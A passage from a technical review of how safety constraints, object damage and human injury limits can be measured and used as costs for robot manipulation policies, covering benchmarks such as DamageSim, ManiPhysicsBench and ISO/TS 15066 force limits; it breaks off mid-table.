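For each task, Fan and colleagues looked for the policy with the smallest share of unsafe successes. If even this policy often breaks a constraint, the problem may lie in the task. Of the 58 tasks, 26 had no policy with a clean record, and on 15 the best policy's successes were unsafe at least a fifth of the time. Four tasks exceeded one half:

| Task | What the robot does | Unsafe successes, best policy |
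|---|---|---|
| PickPlaceDrawerToCounter | Moves an item from a drawer to the counter | 100% |
| LIBERO-Goal task 7 | Turns a knob | 89.5% |
| PickPlaceCounterToCabinet | Moves an item from the counter to a cabinet | 76.7% |
| TurnOnMicrowave | Presses the start button | 57.1% |

Fan and colleagues say these figures suggest that the violation comes more from how the task is set up than from any one policy, but do not prove that it is unavoidable. They leave open whether to relax the constraints.

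The tag rules allow a more definite answer for two of the tasks. When the robot presses the microwave button, only the force, torque and self-collision constraints apply. No episode broke the torque limit and self-collisions were rare, so nearly all the violations must come from contacts of 200 newtons or more. The same holds for the knob. Pressing a button or turning a knob requires contact, but not 200 newtons, which is about the weight of a 20-kilogram sack. The task and the constraint therefore look sound. The violations more likely come from the policies, whose training did not discourage them from pushing too hard, or from the simulator's contact settings. Relaxing the constraint would excuse behaviour that it should count.

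The drawer task is harder to judge because force, tilt and displacement constraints all apply. The policies may be at fault if the violations come from jamming the gripper against the drawer, but the constraint is at fault if they come from tilting an apple by 20 degrees, because an apple can't spill. The stored signals identify the constraint and time step of each violation, so anyone with the recordings could check which caused them.

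Even a rate of 100 per cent doesn't show that a clean success is impossible, because policies for the same benchmark often learn from the same demonstrations and so may share a flaw. At least four of the five RoboCasa policies that Huang and colleagues compared had learned from one collection of human recordings. A single clean success, however it is achieved, proves that the constraint can be kept.

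- **Repeat the same start.** Fan and colleagues ran one policy eight times from each of 20 starting scenes of a LIBERO task in which a bowl sits on a small dish. In 19 of the scenes it produced both safe and unsafe successes, so the task allows a clean solution and the policy simply doesn't find it reliably.
- **Use a motion planner.** Cui and colleagues ran a planner that knew the exact position of every obstacle on a set of tasks with human hands in the way. It succeeded in 87 per cent of attempts without a single collision, compared with 51 per cent for their best policy, which collided in 10 per cent.
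- **Score human operators.** The rules of Huang and colleagues flagged 0.73 per cent of the cases they checked in human demonstrations of RoboCasa tasks, against 6.6 per cent for the policies.

Fan and colleagues also used the repeated starts for training. They formed 607 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe success from the same scene, and trained the policy to prefer the safe one. Averaged over three training runs, the share of safe episodes rose from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent, while the success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 per cent. On the bowl-and-dish task, unsafe successes fell from 15 in 20 test episodes to between 5 and 8. The task and the constraint had not changed, so much of the original problem must have come from the policy.

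In other cases the task itself causes the violation. Huang and colleagues have a rule against touching clean things after raw food, but many kitchen tasks start with raw food already on a board or plate, so a robot that does exactly what the task requires spreads the contamination. They attribute these violations to the benchmark, not the policy.

The distinction matters if the constraint becomes a training cost. If no successful attempt can satisfy the constraint, the robot can comply with a tight cost limit only by leaving the item in the drawer, and a Lagrange multiplier would keep rising until the policy learned to do so. It therefore seems wise to find at least one success that satisfies the constraint on every task before training on the cost.

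### Rules written for each task

A designer can write safety rules into each task instead of switching shared constraints on and off. VLA-Arena, a 2025 benchmark, does this for 170 tasks, with five groups devoted to safety. According to Fan and colleagues, it extends BDDL, a language that describes household tasks by their objects, starting state and goal, so that task definitions can also include formal safety constraints. Violations add to a cost during the episode.

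This approach can permit only the contact that a task needs, but it misses any harm the designer didn't foresee. Huang and colleagues classify VLA-Arena's rules as checks on the scene's state at a given moment, which cannot express that one event must come before another. Cui and colleagues object that VLA-Arena's hazards are mostly simple, inanimate obstacles on a table.

Cui and colleagues use a similar language but a much stricter standard. In one of their example scenes, the robot must not touch a perfume bottle, the bowl must not touch it either, and the gripper must not press too hard on a human hand. Breaking any of these rules immediately ends the episode as a failure. They trained policies on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, which the same planner produced and people screened.

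For off-limits objects, this standard is simple and doesn't depend on simulated force. It over-counts harm because a light touch on the perfume bottle ends the episode just as a smash does. It also misses some harm, because objects that no rule names can fall over without being counted. The hand rule measures only the force perpendicular to the surface at the gripper's fingers, so a forearm that struck the hand would need a separate rule.

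Ending the episode at the first violation also hides information. An attempt that could have succeeded after a violation counts as a failure, and the success rate alone doesn't distinguish a robot that hits things from one that hesitates. In one group of tabletop tasks, the policy with the best results across the whole benchmark succeeded in 58 per cent of attempts and collided in 2.7 per cent, so most of its failures were not collisions. Cui and colleagues attribute such failures to hesitant or roundabout movements and to grasping the wrong object.

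Forbidding certain contacts or capping force does not catch mistakes of order or timing, such as letting go of a plate when it is halfway into a cabinet. Huang and colleagues write rules for these mistakes in temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". One rule requires every grasp to stay stable until release. Another requires a released object to come to rest within five seconds, and a third forbids the robot from letting go of an object it is putting into a cabinet until the object is fully inside. A program checks each rule at every control step and resets after a violation, so it can count repeated violations.

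Such rules need considerable revision before they work. Read literally, the grasp rule fails a robot that is still holding the object properly when the recording ends, and passes one that drops the object if the software mistakes the fall for a release. Huang and colleagues therefore split it into two rules, one requiring stability during the hold and the other requiring evidence that the release was deliberate. The stability rule still misses gradual slipping, because it compares each step only with the previous one and allows 3 centimetres of slip between them. An object sliding through the fingers at 10 centimetres a second moves half a centimetre per step, so it passes until it drops and violates the release rule.

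Under these rules, 29 to 42 per cent of RoboCasa episodes and 3 to 27 per cent of LIBERO episodes contained a violation, depending on which of the seven policies was tested. The RoboCasa figures are lower than those of Fan and colleagues, but the tasks differ, so the gap doesn't show that either set of rules is too strict or too lax.

ManiGuard (2026) also applies temporal logic at each step, in 200 tasks of its own and on a physical Franka arm. Fan and colleagues report that its verdicts are yes or no, like those of Huang and colleagues, so they don't record how bad a violation was.

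Contact lists and force ceilings each cover cases that the other doesn't, and a cost could combine them by giving each pair of bodies its own limit. For the cereal task, it might allow no contact between the box and the wineglass, up to a moderate force between the box and the shelf, and a force within a set range between the gripper and the box. The designer would have to justify more numbers, and each pair's limit should depend on what the objects can withstand.

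## How is damage to an object computed?

A sensible force limit for a wineglass would be far too strict for a wooden block, but most robot simulators treat both as rigid bodies that never crack, dent or spill. A designer therefore has to compute damage from the simulated motions and forces, using methods that range from one-line rules to a simulation of the material itself.

### Simple proxies

The simplest rules need only positions and speeds. An object that falls from rest through a height h lands at a speed of √(2gh), so a glass lands at 1.4 metres per second after a 10-centimetre drop and at 4.2 metres per second after falling from a 90-centimetre worktop. A limit on fall height doesn't use contact forces, so it is mostly unaffected by the engine's contact settings. However, it doesn't distinguish a rug from a tiled floor, and it doesn't detect damage when the arm knocks a glass sideways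 into a wall. It also penalises a robot for carefully lowering a glass from a cupboard, unless the rule applies only while the gripper isn't holding the object. A limit on impact speed covers the sideways knock but still doesn't account for the surface.

Huang and colleagues require a released object to come to rest, so a bottle that rolls away fails. However, a mug simulated as a rigid body could land hard, lie still and pass, even though a real mug would have broken.

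Tilt serves as a proxy for spilling because many simulators don't model liquids. Still water reaches the rim of a mug when the tangent of the tilt angle equals the gap between water and rim divided by the mug's radius. In a mug 8 centimetres across, water 1 centimetre below the rim reaches it at 14 degrees, and water 5 centimetres below reaches it at 51 degrees. The 15-degree limit that Fan and colleagues use suits a full mug but is much too strict for a half-empty one. It also misses sloshing, since accelerating an upright mug sideways at 2.6 metres per second squared tilts the water surface by 15 degrees. Huang and colleagues instead require transferred objects or liquids to end up fully inside the receiving container. This is closer to what people care about, but it works only if the simulator models the contents.

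Slip in the grasp is mainly a warning of damage. A glass that slides 2 centimetres through the fingers but stays in the grasp is still intact. Penalizing only slip would also encourage the robot to squeeze harder, which could break the glass.

A single force ceiling fails because the force that causes damage varies widely between objects. In *MANIPHYSICSBENCH*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) calculated the grip force that damages various objects. The median force per finger was 1.6 newtons for a plastic portion cup, 5 for an egg and 64 for a walnut. The 200-newton ceiling in SafeVLA-Bench is about 40 times the egg's figure, so it won't protect an egg, though it may protect furniture.

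Some household simulators have built-in breakage. In AI2-THOR, which simulates furnished rooms, designers mark certain kinds of object as breakable, and a hard enough knock switches such an object's flag from intact to broken. The flag clearly signals when an object breaks, but it has only two values, so a knock that almost breaks a plate leaves the same record as a gentle touch. It also covers only the objects that designers marked.

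### DamageSim: a health score from contact forces

The health score of Balaji and colleagues comes from a program called DamageSim. It runs alongside the simulator and doesn't alter the physics, so a glass with a health of 0 still stands there looking whole. At every physics step it does the following for each link, meaning each rigid part of an object or robot:

1. It collects all the contact forces on the link, and the link's acceleration.
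2. It splits each force into a part along the acceleration and a part across it. It then adds up the sizes of the parts along the acceleration over all contacts, and does the same for the parts across it.
3. It multiplies each of the two sums by a weight and adds the results to get a load.
4. It subtracts a threshold from the load, multiplies any excess by a damage rate, and takes the result off the link's health.

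$$L=\alpha F_{\parallel}+\beta F_{\perp},\qquad h_t=h_{t-1}-\Lambda\,\max(L-L_0,\,0)$$

Here F∥ and F⊥ are the sums parallel and perpendicular to the acceleration, α and β are their weights, L₀ is the threshold, Λ is the damage rate, and h is the health. An object's health is the lowest health among its links.

The damage score splits contact force into blows and sustained load. When a falling glass hits a shelf, the shelf pushes in the direction of the glass's acceleration, so the push counts as a blow. When two fingers squeeze a glass, their pushes cancel and the glass hardly accelerates in that direction, so they count as sustained load. The score still includes both pushes because it adds their magnitudes rather than their vectors. Balaji and colleagues give the example of a paper cup, which survives a drop better than a squeeze and so needs a higher weight on sustained load.

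Suppose a gripper knocks the object it is holding against a shelf. The shelf pushes back with 40 newtons along the direction of the object's deceleration, and the two fingers each press with 10 newtons perpendicular to it. The published settings include a wineglass but no wooden block, so the table shows the block twice, once with the default settings and once with the settings for a pedestal table.

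| | Wineglass | Wooden block, default settings | Wooden block, table settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight along, α | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Weight across, β | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Threshold, L₀ | 15 | 30 | 150 |
| Damage rate, Λ | 100 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Load | 40 + 10 = 50 | 40 + 20 = 60 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Health lost in one step | 35 × 100, so all of it | 30 × 0.1 = 3 | 0 |
| Health afterwards | 0 | 97 | 100 |

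The wineglass loses 100 points for each newton above its threshold, so its score is almost a pass-or-fail test with a 15-newton limit. Only sturdier objects lose points gradually.

The formula also has some odd consequences. It contains no duration, so halving the physics step doubles the health that the block loses to the same lasting push. It also counts resting weight as load, so a 5-kilogram object with the default settings would carry 49 newtons while standing on the floor, lose 1.9 points per step and be "destroyed" after 53 steps. This may be why the chair and the stand in the published list have such small weights and high thresholds. When the robot holds an object still, the object has almost no acceleration, so the direction of the split may be little more than numerical noise. If two fingers each press a wineglass with 10 newtons, the load is a harmless 10 newtons when that direction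 lies across the grip, but 20 newtons, enough to destroy the glass, when it lies along the grip. An implementation would need to guard against this noise.

The robot has its own settings, which count force along the acceleration at only 1 per cent and use a threshold of 70 newtons and a damage rate of 0.2. An arm that leans on a worktop with 80 newtons loses 2 health points per step and drops below a health of 95 on the third step. If the arm hits something with 500 newtons in line with its deceleration, the load is 5 newtons, which is below the threshold, so the arm loses no health.

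Balaji and colleagues say that choosing settings doesn't require strong expertise, because a user can start from a similar object and adjust. The published values suggest that this process is imprecise, since a beer bottle and a wineglass both have a threshold of 15 newtons, while a wine bottle has 50 and a coffee cup 150. These values may work well for teaching a robot to avoid hitting bottles, but they are not estimates of the force that would break one.

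The thermal and fluid models follow the same pattern. An object loses health for each degree its temperature is above an upper limit or below a lower one. The upper limit is 40 degrees for the robot and 50 for a laptop. At 60 degrees, the robot loses 20 points per step and the laptop loses 1. The simulator supplies one temperature per object, so the score can't show which part got too hot. For liquids, DamageSim counts the simulated particles that touch a link. A laptop takes no damage from up to 20 particles and loses 5 points per step for each additional one, so 24 particles ruin it in five steps. The number of particles in a spill depends on their size, so a user who changes the particle size should also change the threshold. Only the robot, the laptop and a digital camera have fluid settings, so a soaked bag of flour would apparently keep its full health.

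### What the health score reveals and changes

Balaji and colleagues used the score to test GR00T, a VLA from Nvidia, without further training. The table shows five of the eight tasks.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% | 34 |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% | 41 |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% | 51 |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% | 8 |
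| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29 |

Here "without damage" means no loss of health at all, whereas in Balaji and colleagues' other experiments an attempt is safe if every object's health stays above 95. Even so, the microwave door's average health of 34 indicates heavy damage, at least on DamageSim's scale. In the last task no successful attempt caused damage, so the low average health must come from the failed attempts. They report 30 attempts per task, but all the percentages are multiples of 4, which would fit 25 attempts better.

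They also trained policies with the score. The reward at each step was the task reward minus a fixed weight times the health lost, so this was a penalty and not a cost limit. Averages hide how different the three experiments were:

- **Cereal box.** The starting policy had learned from people who had no damage display. A small added network chose the random noise from which this policy generates each movement, and the policy itself stayed frozen. Safe completion rose from 13 to 33 per cent.
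- **Cup of water.** The starting policy had copied 50 human demonstrations, half of them unsafe. It completed the task every time, but safely in only 20 per cent of attempts. After 30,000 steps of practice with the penalty, it was safe in 100 per cent.
- **Plate.** A policy learned from scratch to place a plate on a counter. When the reward depended only on the plate's distance from the target, the policy learned to drop the plate, since falling is the quickest way down. Almost none of its attempts were safe, compared with over 80 per cent when training included the penalty.

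The plate result is the clearest case for a damage cost, because the harmful behaviour scored highest under the reward as written. The cereal result is the most discouraging, since two thirds of attempts still ended in failure or damage after training.

In the trial on a real arm, filtering the training recordings by health cut unsafe behaviour from 75 to 15 per cent, and safe completions rose from 5 to 65 per cent. The policies received object positions instead of camera images, which made the move from simulator to reality easier. When pouring water, the safer policy also kept further from the laptop.

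The trial supports the claim that filtering recordings by simulated health makes a robot more careful. It doesn't test whether the health values are accurate, because any signal that marked toppled bottles and wet laptops would have removed many of the same recordings. Balaji and colleagues nevertheless take their results as evidence that the approximations are faithful enough to real damage.

### ManiPhysicsBench: a breaking force for each grasp

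Park and colleagues object that DamageSim's criteria are annotated by hand instead of derived from the object's properties, and that they don't account for where the gripper holds the object. Their alternative method calculates a separate threshold for each grasp after the episode ends.

The calculation starts from a library of 91 objects. Each entry contains the object's 3D shape, its wall thickness where that matters, and its material properties, with the publications they come from. A policy first attempts the task in an ordinary simulator with rigid objects. The program then finds every grasp, defined as a period of at least 0.2 seconds in which both jaws touch the object, and records the contact points, the squeeze direction and the largest sustained force.

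A finite-element solver divides the object into many small pieces and calculates how each one stretches and bends. It simulates pressing on the object at the recorded points through soft silicone pads, and raises the force until the object meets its damage criterion. The force at that point is the damage threshold, which also accounts for the slight drop in the motor's push as the pads and the object give way. If the recorded force was higher than the threshold, the grasp counts as damaging, and one damaging grasp makes the whole episode unsafe.

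| Object | What counts as damage | Median damaging force per finger |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | Tension in the shell reaches the strength of eggshell | 5.1 N |
| Walnut | Tension in the shell reaches the strength of walnut shell | 63.5 N |
| Strawberry | 1 per cent of the volume deforms permanently | 6.4 N |
| Boiled potato | 1 per cent of the volume deforms permanently | 8.2 N |
| Plastic portion cup | Any part of the wall deforms permanently, or the opposite walls nearly meet | 1.6 N |

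Park and colleagues tested ten VLAs in SimplerEnv, a simulator with a small WidowX arm, with 12 attempts per object each. Excluding the sturdiest objects, such as the walnut, the success rate was 48.3 per cent, but the object stayed undamaged in only 13.5 per cent of attempts. On LIBERO, which uses a larger arm, the corresponding rates for twelve VLAs were 12.3 and 1.9 per cent.

The egg was among the worst cases. In SimplerEnv, the policies completed the task in 45 per cent of attempts, but they did so without damaging the egg in only one attempt out of 120. The portion cup's damage threshold varies strongly with where the jaws press. Successful attempts left the cup intact 57 per cent of the time on LIBERO (8 of 14) but only 7 per cent of the time in SimplerEnv (2 of 28). A single threshold for the cup would have hidden this difference, though the samples are small.

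### How far to trust the egg

Park and colleagues' best check of their predictions is also for the egg. They took the stiffness and strength of eggshell from tests that pulled on pieces of shell, and predicted the force needed to break half-eggshells in separate compression tests, without adjusting anything. The predictions were 8 to 21 per cent too high, depending on whether the load was on the side, the sharp end or the blunt end, which is close for a brittle natural material.

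The benchmark, however, uses a 5-newton threshold, which marks the first crack on the inside of the shell, directly under the pad. In the laboratory tests, this crack stopped growing before the shell gave way. The measured half-shells broke at roughly 35 to 50 newtons. Park and colleagues justify the 5-newton threshold with the American grading rules, under which even a very fine hairline crack disqualifies an egg from the top grades.

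Among the damaged eggs in SimplerEnv, the median grip was about twice the threshold, which is very roughly 10 newtons. Half-shells differ from whole eggs held between soft pads, but most of these eggs would probably have had a hairline crack and still held together. A packing plant would reject them, but someone cooking at home wouldn't notice the crack, so a cost for a household robot could reasonably use a higher threshold, which the solver could calculate.

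The recorded forces are also uncertain because they depend on the gripper's stiffness, which is a simulator setting. The simulated gripper moves towards a target opening, and each finger pushes 1 newton harder for every millimetre the object keeps the gripper from that target. When Park and colleagues halved the recorded forces to imitate a softer gripper, safe success in SimplerEnv rose from 13.5 to 24.9 per cent, and when they doubled them it fell to 3.6 per cent. Most of the rise came from the strawberry, whose forces lay close to its threshold. Errors of a factor of two in the thresholds would have much the same effect, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The gap between success and safe success persisted at all three force levels.

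Only the egg is checked against a measured breaking force, so Park and colleagues compensate by using lenient damage thresholds for the other objects. For example, they count a strawberry as damaged only when more than 1 per cent of its flesh is permanently deformed. They acknowledge that their predictions still need direct tests on physical robots.

### Teaching a policy to grip gently

The policies may crush objects because they mostly commanded the gripper to open or close fully, and did much the same for an egg as for a walnut. Many training pipelines reduce the gripper's recorded position to "open" or "closed", so a policy trained this way never gets an example of closing gently.

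Park and colleagues changed the labels in a collection of 53,192 human demonstrations. They used a language model to identify fragile objects from the written instructions. For 8,836 demonstrations, they changed the label so that the gripper would close only as far as needed to apply a suitable force. When they had figures for both the force needed to lift the object and the force estimated to damage it, they used the midpoint. They then trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model called QwenGR00T on the relabeled collection.

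| QwenGR00T in SimplerEnv | Public version | Trained on the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 70.8% | 38.9% |
| Safe success | 13.9% | 25.0% |
| Share of successes that left the object intact | 19.6% | 64.3% |

The new version had 18 safe successes in 72 attempts, up from 10, but overall success almost halved. Seven of the eight extra safe successes involved the boiled potato. Success with the egg fell from 58 to 8 per cent, and none of those successes were safe. Results with the paper cup and the portion cup didn't improve either, probably because the instructions in the demonstrations just call them cups.

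A weaker grip on everything could have produced the same gain. To rule this out, Park and colleagues ran both versions on a slippery ice cube, which needs a firm grip. Both closed the gripper almost fully and succeeded about equally often, in 50 and 58 per cent of attempts, so the new version seems to vary its grip with the object. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the public version was trained on more data and with a different set-up.

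### Simulating the deformation itself

Both methods described so far apply a damage rule to an object that stays rigid while the robot handles it, so an egg that cracks in the solver doesn't leak or slip out of the gripper. *RFW-S* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets soft everyday objects deform during the episode.

RFW-S is a collection of 83,365 simulated objects in 485 categories, from sponges and sweets to bags and clothes. A language model estimated the material settings of 100,000 candidates, which were then corrected using a simulated drop. With those settings fixed, each object had to behave plausibly in a different test, such as being squeezed and released. Filled soft objects had the lowest pass rate, at 61 per cent. Only 3 of 206 gummy sweets passed. These tests check whether objects squash and fold believably, but they don't establish the force at which a real object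 would tear or break.

Guo and colleagues score damage using the deformation gradient, a 3 × 3 matrix F that describes how the material around each simulated particle has stretched, sheared and turned. If none of these has happened, F equals the identity matrix I.

$$D=\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(\frac{q-a}{b-a}\right),\qquad q=\max_{t}\;Q_{0.95}\big(\lVert F-I\rVert\big)$$

The quantity q is the 95th percentile of the change over all particles, at the worst moment of contact. The limits a and b depend on how fragile the object is, and a score D of 0.25 or more counts as damage.

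Four grasping methods each handled 1,000 objects, all variants of seven basic shapes. Of the 4,000 outcomes, 3,079 were successful grasps, and all 4,000 counted as damaged. A score that marks every outcome as damaged doesn't distinguish good grasps from bad ones, and as a training cost it would be close to a constant penalty for touching anything.

The score also rises when an object rotates without deforming. For a rigid object that rotates by an angle θ, the change ‖F − I‖ equals 2√2 sin(θ/2). With the limits for medium fragility, 0.25 and 0.60, a rotation of about 14 degrees reaches the damage mark. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and suggest a strain measure that ignores rotation, calibrated against real damage. It is unclear whether rotation or real deformation caused the 4,000 flags.

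Guo and colleagues' trial with tofu is more encouraging, and it doesn't use this score. The simulated tofu has its own damage model, in which the material weakens as permanent deformation builds up. They simulated two grasps of the same block with the same material settings. The block broke apart during lifting when the gripper closed hard, but reached the plate whole when the gripper closed moderately. They got the same two outcomes when they replayed the gripper movements on a physical Piper arm with real tofu.

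Guo and colleagues conclude that the material response is physically accurate, but two grasps on one kind of food are weak evidence for that. The real breaking point lies between the two closures, but the breaking point of many less accurate models would too. Testing a series of intermediate closures, each repeated on several blocks, would show how closely the simulated breaking point matches the real one.

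### Choosing a method

| Method | Accuracy | Computing cost | Damage covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple proxies | Rough, with one limit for many objects | Almost none | One kind per rule |
| Hand-set parameters (DamageSim) | Only as good as the settings, which rest on judgement | A few sums per contact at each physics step | Blows, squeezing, heat and liquid, for objects and the robot |
| Material-based thresholds (ManiPhysicsBench) | 8 to 21 per cent too high for breaking half-eggshells, less certain elsewhere | Minutes to most of an hour per grasp | Squeezing between two jaws |
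| Full deformation (RFW-S) | Correct outcome for two tofu grasps, unreliable damage score | Thousands of particles at each physics step | Squeezing, tearing and falls of soft objects |

The solver is too slow to supply a cost during training. Park and colleagues report a median of 273 seconds per grasp for the boiled potato and 531 for the strawberry, and one calculation for a paper cup took 49 minutes. At 273 seconds each, 10,000 grasps would take one machine about a month. That is acceptable for an evaluation, especially since the program can reuse results, but reinforcement learning needs far more grasps.

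It also doesn't account for drops and knocks, which cause most household glass breakage. DamageSim handles these, as well as heat and water, with negligible computation, so it seems the best of the four for training despite its loose settings. The tofu simulation also simulates a falling block, but it uses 6,460 particles for a single object, and a kitchen contains dozens.

A designer could combine the methods by running the solver once for a range of grip positions on each object, storing the thresholds, and having DamageSim look them up during training. Park and colleagues already do something similar when the solver fails to reach an answer, by taking the median threshold of the five nearest grasps on the same object. The egg would be a good object to start with, because the published DamageSim settings have no entry for it, although one of the tasks is to lift an egg. If the default settings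 apply, the egg begins to lose health when each finger presses with 15 newtons, whereas the solver predicts the first crack at about 5 newtons.

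## Can injury limits for people serve as costs?

The damage thresholds for eggs and wineglasses come from hand-set parameters, calculations and a few laboratory tests. For people, engineers have decades of measurements from crash-test dummies, donated bodies and volunteers. A designer can turn injury limits based on these measurements into costs, but each limit applies to a particular harm, from slight pain to a fractured skull, so a robot that stays under the limit for one harm may still cause another.

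### What car crash tests measure

Car engineers crash vehicles with instrumented dummies inside and convert the readings into severity indices, each tied to one part of the body. The best known is the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which depends only on how the head accelerates:

$$\mathrm{HIC}=\max_{t_1,\,t_2}\;(t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2}a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}$$

Here a is the head's acceleration in multiples of gravity (g), and t₁ and t₂ are the start and end times, in seconds, of the part of the impact that gives the largest value. A common version caps this interval at 36 milliseconds, and car regulators long used 1,000 as the limit for the result.

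The power of 2.5 makes the criterion very sensitive to speed. A head that steadily gains 2 metres per second over 10 milliseconds accelerates at about 20 g and has an HIC of about 19. Car crash tests usually begin at around 10 metres per second, and a head that gains that much speed in the same time has an HIC of about 1,050.

The acceleration must be entered in g. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, point out that early robotics papers used metres per second squared, which inflates the result about 300 times. This mistake is easy to repeat with a simulator that reports SI units.

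For the chest, the compression criterion measures how far the ribcage is pushed in. The viscous criterion multiplies the relative compression by the speed of compression, so it matters mostly for fast blows. The simplest criterion is the contact force, which engineers compare with the force that breaks a particular bone. Haddadin and colleagues use 660 newtons for the upper jaw (maxilla).

### Crash tests with robots

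Haddadin and colleagues took a 14-kilogram robot arm to the crash-test centre of the German Automobile Club and drove it into a standard dummy at 0.2 to 2 metres per second. Every injury index for the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the range that Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, colours green. A volunteer then took blows of up to 2.7 metres per second to the chest, abdomen and shoulder, and up to 1.5 metres per second to the head, without injury.

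Haddadin and colleagues also drove industrial robots of 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms into a replica of the dummy's head. The HIC rose with the robot's mass but then levelled off. Even at 3.7 metres per second, the heaviest robot produced an HIC of 246, which corresponds to a 3.6 per cent chance of serious injury. They compare being hit by an enormous robot to running into a wall at the same speed. In their model, a robot with an effective mass of 17 kilograms at the point of contact produces 90 per cent of the force of an infinitely heavy one.

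These robots can injure people even when the HIC is low. The contact forces reached thousands of newtons, enough to break bones in the face. In simulations with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, a heavy robot could break most facial bones at 0.5 to 1 metre per second, while the forehead withstood about 2 metres per second. Haddadin and colleagues conclude that the HIC is the wrong measure for robots and recommend contact force and chest compression instead. A cost based on the HIC would be close to zero for nearly everything a robot arm does, including impacts that break a person's jaw.

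The robot's mass matters much more when the head cannot move away. Haddadin and colleagues simulated this case at a contact speed of 2 metres per second, with each robot braking as hard as it could after contact.

| Robot | Force on a clamped upper jaw | Force on a clamped forehead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 kg | 1,200 N, fracture | 3,500 N, no fracture |
| 54 kg | 2,200 N, fracture | 6,900 N, fracture |
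| 235 kg | 5,100 N, fracture | 16,300 N, fracture |
| 2,350 kg | 23,600 N, fracture | 86,300 N, fracture |

A light arm can also cause serious injury at low speed. When it is almost fully stretched, its motors can push along its length with enough force to crush a head trapped against a wall. The head hardly accelerates, so the HIC stays near zero. In a simulation, a collision detector that reacted at 2 per cent of the motors' maximum torque kept the force below the 660 newtons that break the jaw.

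The same detector did not help with free impacts. The blow to the dummy's head lasted 6 to 10 milliseconds and was almost over before the joint torque began to rise. A detector triggered by contact can therefore limit crushing but not blows, so a cost for blows has to depend on how the robot moves before it touches anyone.

Haddadin and colleagues classify injuries from sharp tools but report no measurements of them. They suggest judging cuts by energy density, the energy delivered per unit area. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft document on contact with machines in general, contains energy-density limits, such as 0.18 joules per square centimetre for its mildest class of impact. Force limits alone aren't enough for blades. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asks whether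 a robot too weak to hurt anyone is still acceptable when it handles a knife.

### Limits based on pain

ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, covers industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It limits contact to the onset of pain, a much milder harm than the crash-test criteria address. It gives limits for 29 places on the body, as forces for blunt surfaces and as pressures for smaller, harder ones.

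The specification distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part against something and the person can't pull away, from transient contact, in which the body part is free to recoil. For most of the body, the transient limit is twice the quasi-static one. For example, a robot may press on a clamped chest with up to 140 newtons and bump a free one with up to 280. The specification allows no impacts to the head, according to Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute.

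The pressure limits come from tests on 100 volunteers, but the force limits come from a literature survey and are officially preliminary. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues set out to replace the force limits with ones based on measurements on 112 volunteers. For clamping, a machine pushed a contact piece into the body at 1 millimetre per second until the volunteer felt slight pain and pressed a switch. For impacts, a pendulum struck the same place a little faster each time until the volunteer said "stop".

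The table compares the force limits in newtons. "Clamped" means quasi-static contact and "free" means transient contact.

| Body part | ISO/TS 15066, clamped | ISO/TS 15066, free | Behrens and colleagues, clamped | Behrens and colleagues, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breastbone | 140 | 280 | 80 | 110 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 60 | 90 |
| Back of the hand | 140 | 280 | 150 | 250 |
| Thigh | 220 | 440 | 140 | 200 |
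| Shin | 130 | 260 | 150 | 260 |

The measured limits agree well with those in the specification for the hand and shin, but the measured impact limits for the trunk and thigh are less than half the specified values. Some of the gap may come from the test, because the blunt contact piece was a foam disc only 3 centimetres wide and the volunteers' bodies were strapped in place. The factor of two between impact and clamping limits is also rough. For blunt contact, Behrens and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.8, with a range of 1.1 to 2.7 across body parts.

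The limits are less protective than "onset of pain" suggests. Behrens and colleagues set each one at the 75th percentile of the measured pain thresholds, to match the percentile behind the specification's pressure limits, so three quarters of people would already feel some pain at the limit. The margin against injury is larger, since bruising or swelling began at roughly three times the onset of pain in earlier small studies.

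The data don't cover children or frail older people, because the volunteers were healthy and of working age. The doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle as too dangerous, so Behrens and colleagues estimated its limit as 1.2 times that of the temple.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. In the British edition, BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the contact limits appear in an annex marked "informative", so they are guidance, not requirements. According to InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, a trade guide, the limit values did not change. The standard excludes household products and service robots that the public can approach, so it does not cover the home robots that most VLA benchmarks imitate.

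### From a force limit to a speed limit

A force limit becomes much more useful for planning once it is a speed limit, since a robot can control its speed before it touches anyone. ISO/TS 15066 makes the conversion by treating the body part as a spring. When the robot hits it, the energy of their relative motion goes into compressing the spring. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/(2k), so at the limit

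$$\frac{F^2}{2k}=\frac{1}{2}\,\mu v^2\quad\Rightarrow\quad v=\frac{F}{\sqrt{k\mu}},\qquad \mu=\frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

Here v is the relative speed, m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, and μ is their reduced mass. Haddadin and colleagues derive the same relation for the peak force on the head. The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as its load plus half the mass of its moving parts, so an arm with 18 kilograms of moving parts and a 1-kilogram load has an estimated effective mass of 10 kilograms.

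| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Effective mass of the body part | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Spring constant | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm |
| Reduced mass with a 10 kg robot | 0.57 kg | 8 kg |
| Transient force limit | 280 N | 280 N |
| Energy at the limit | 0.52 J | 1.57 J |
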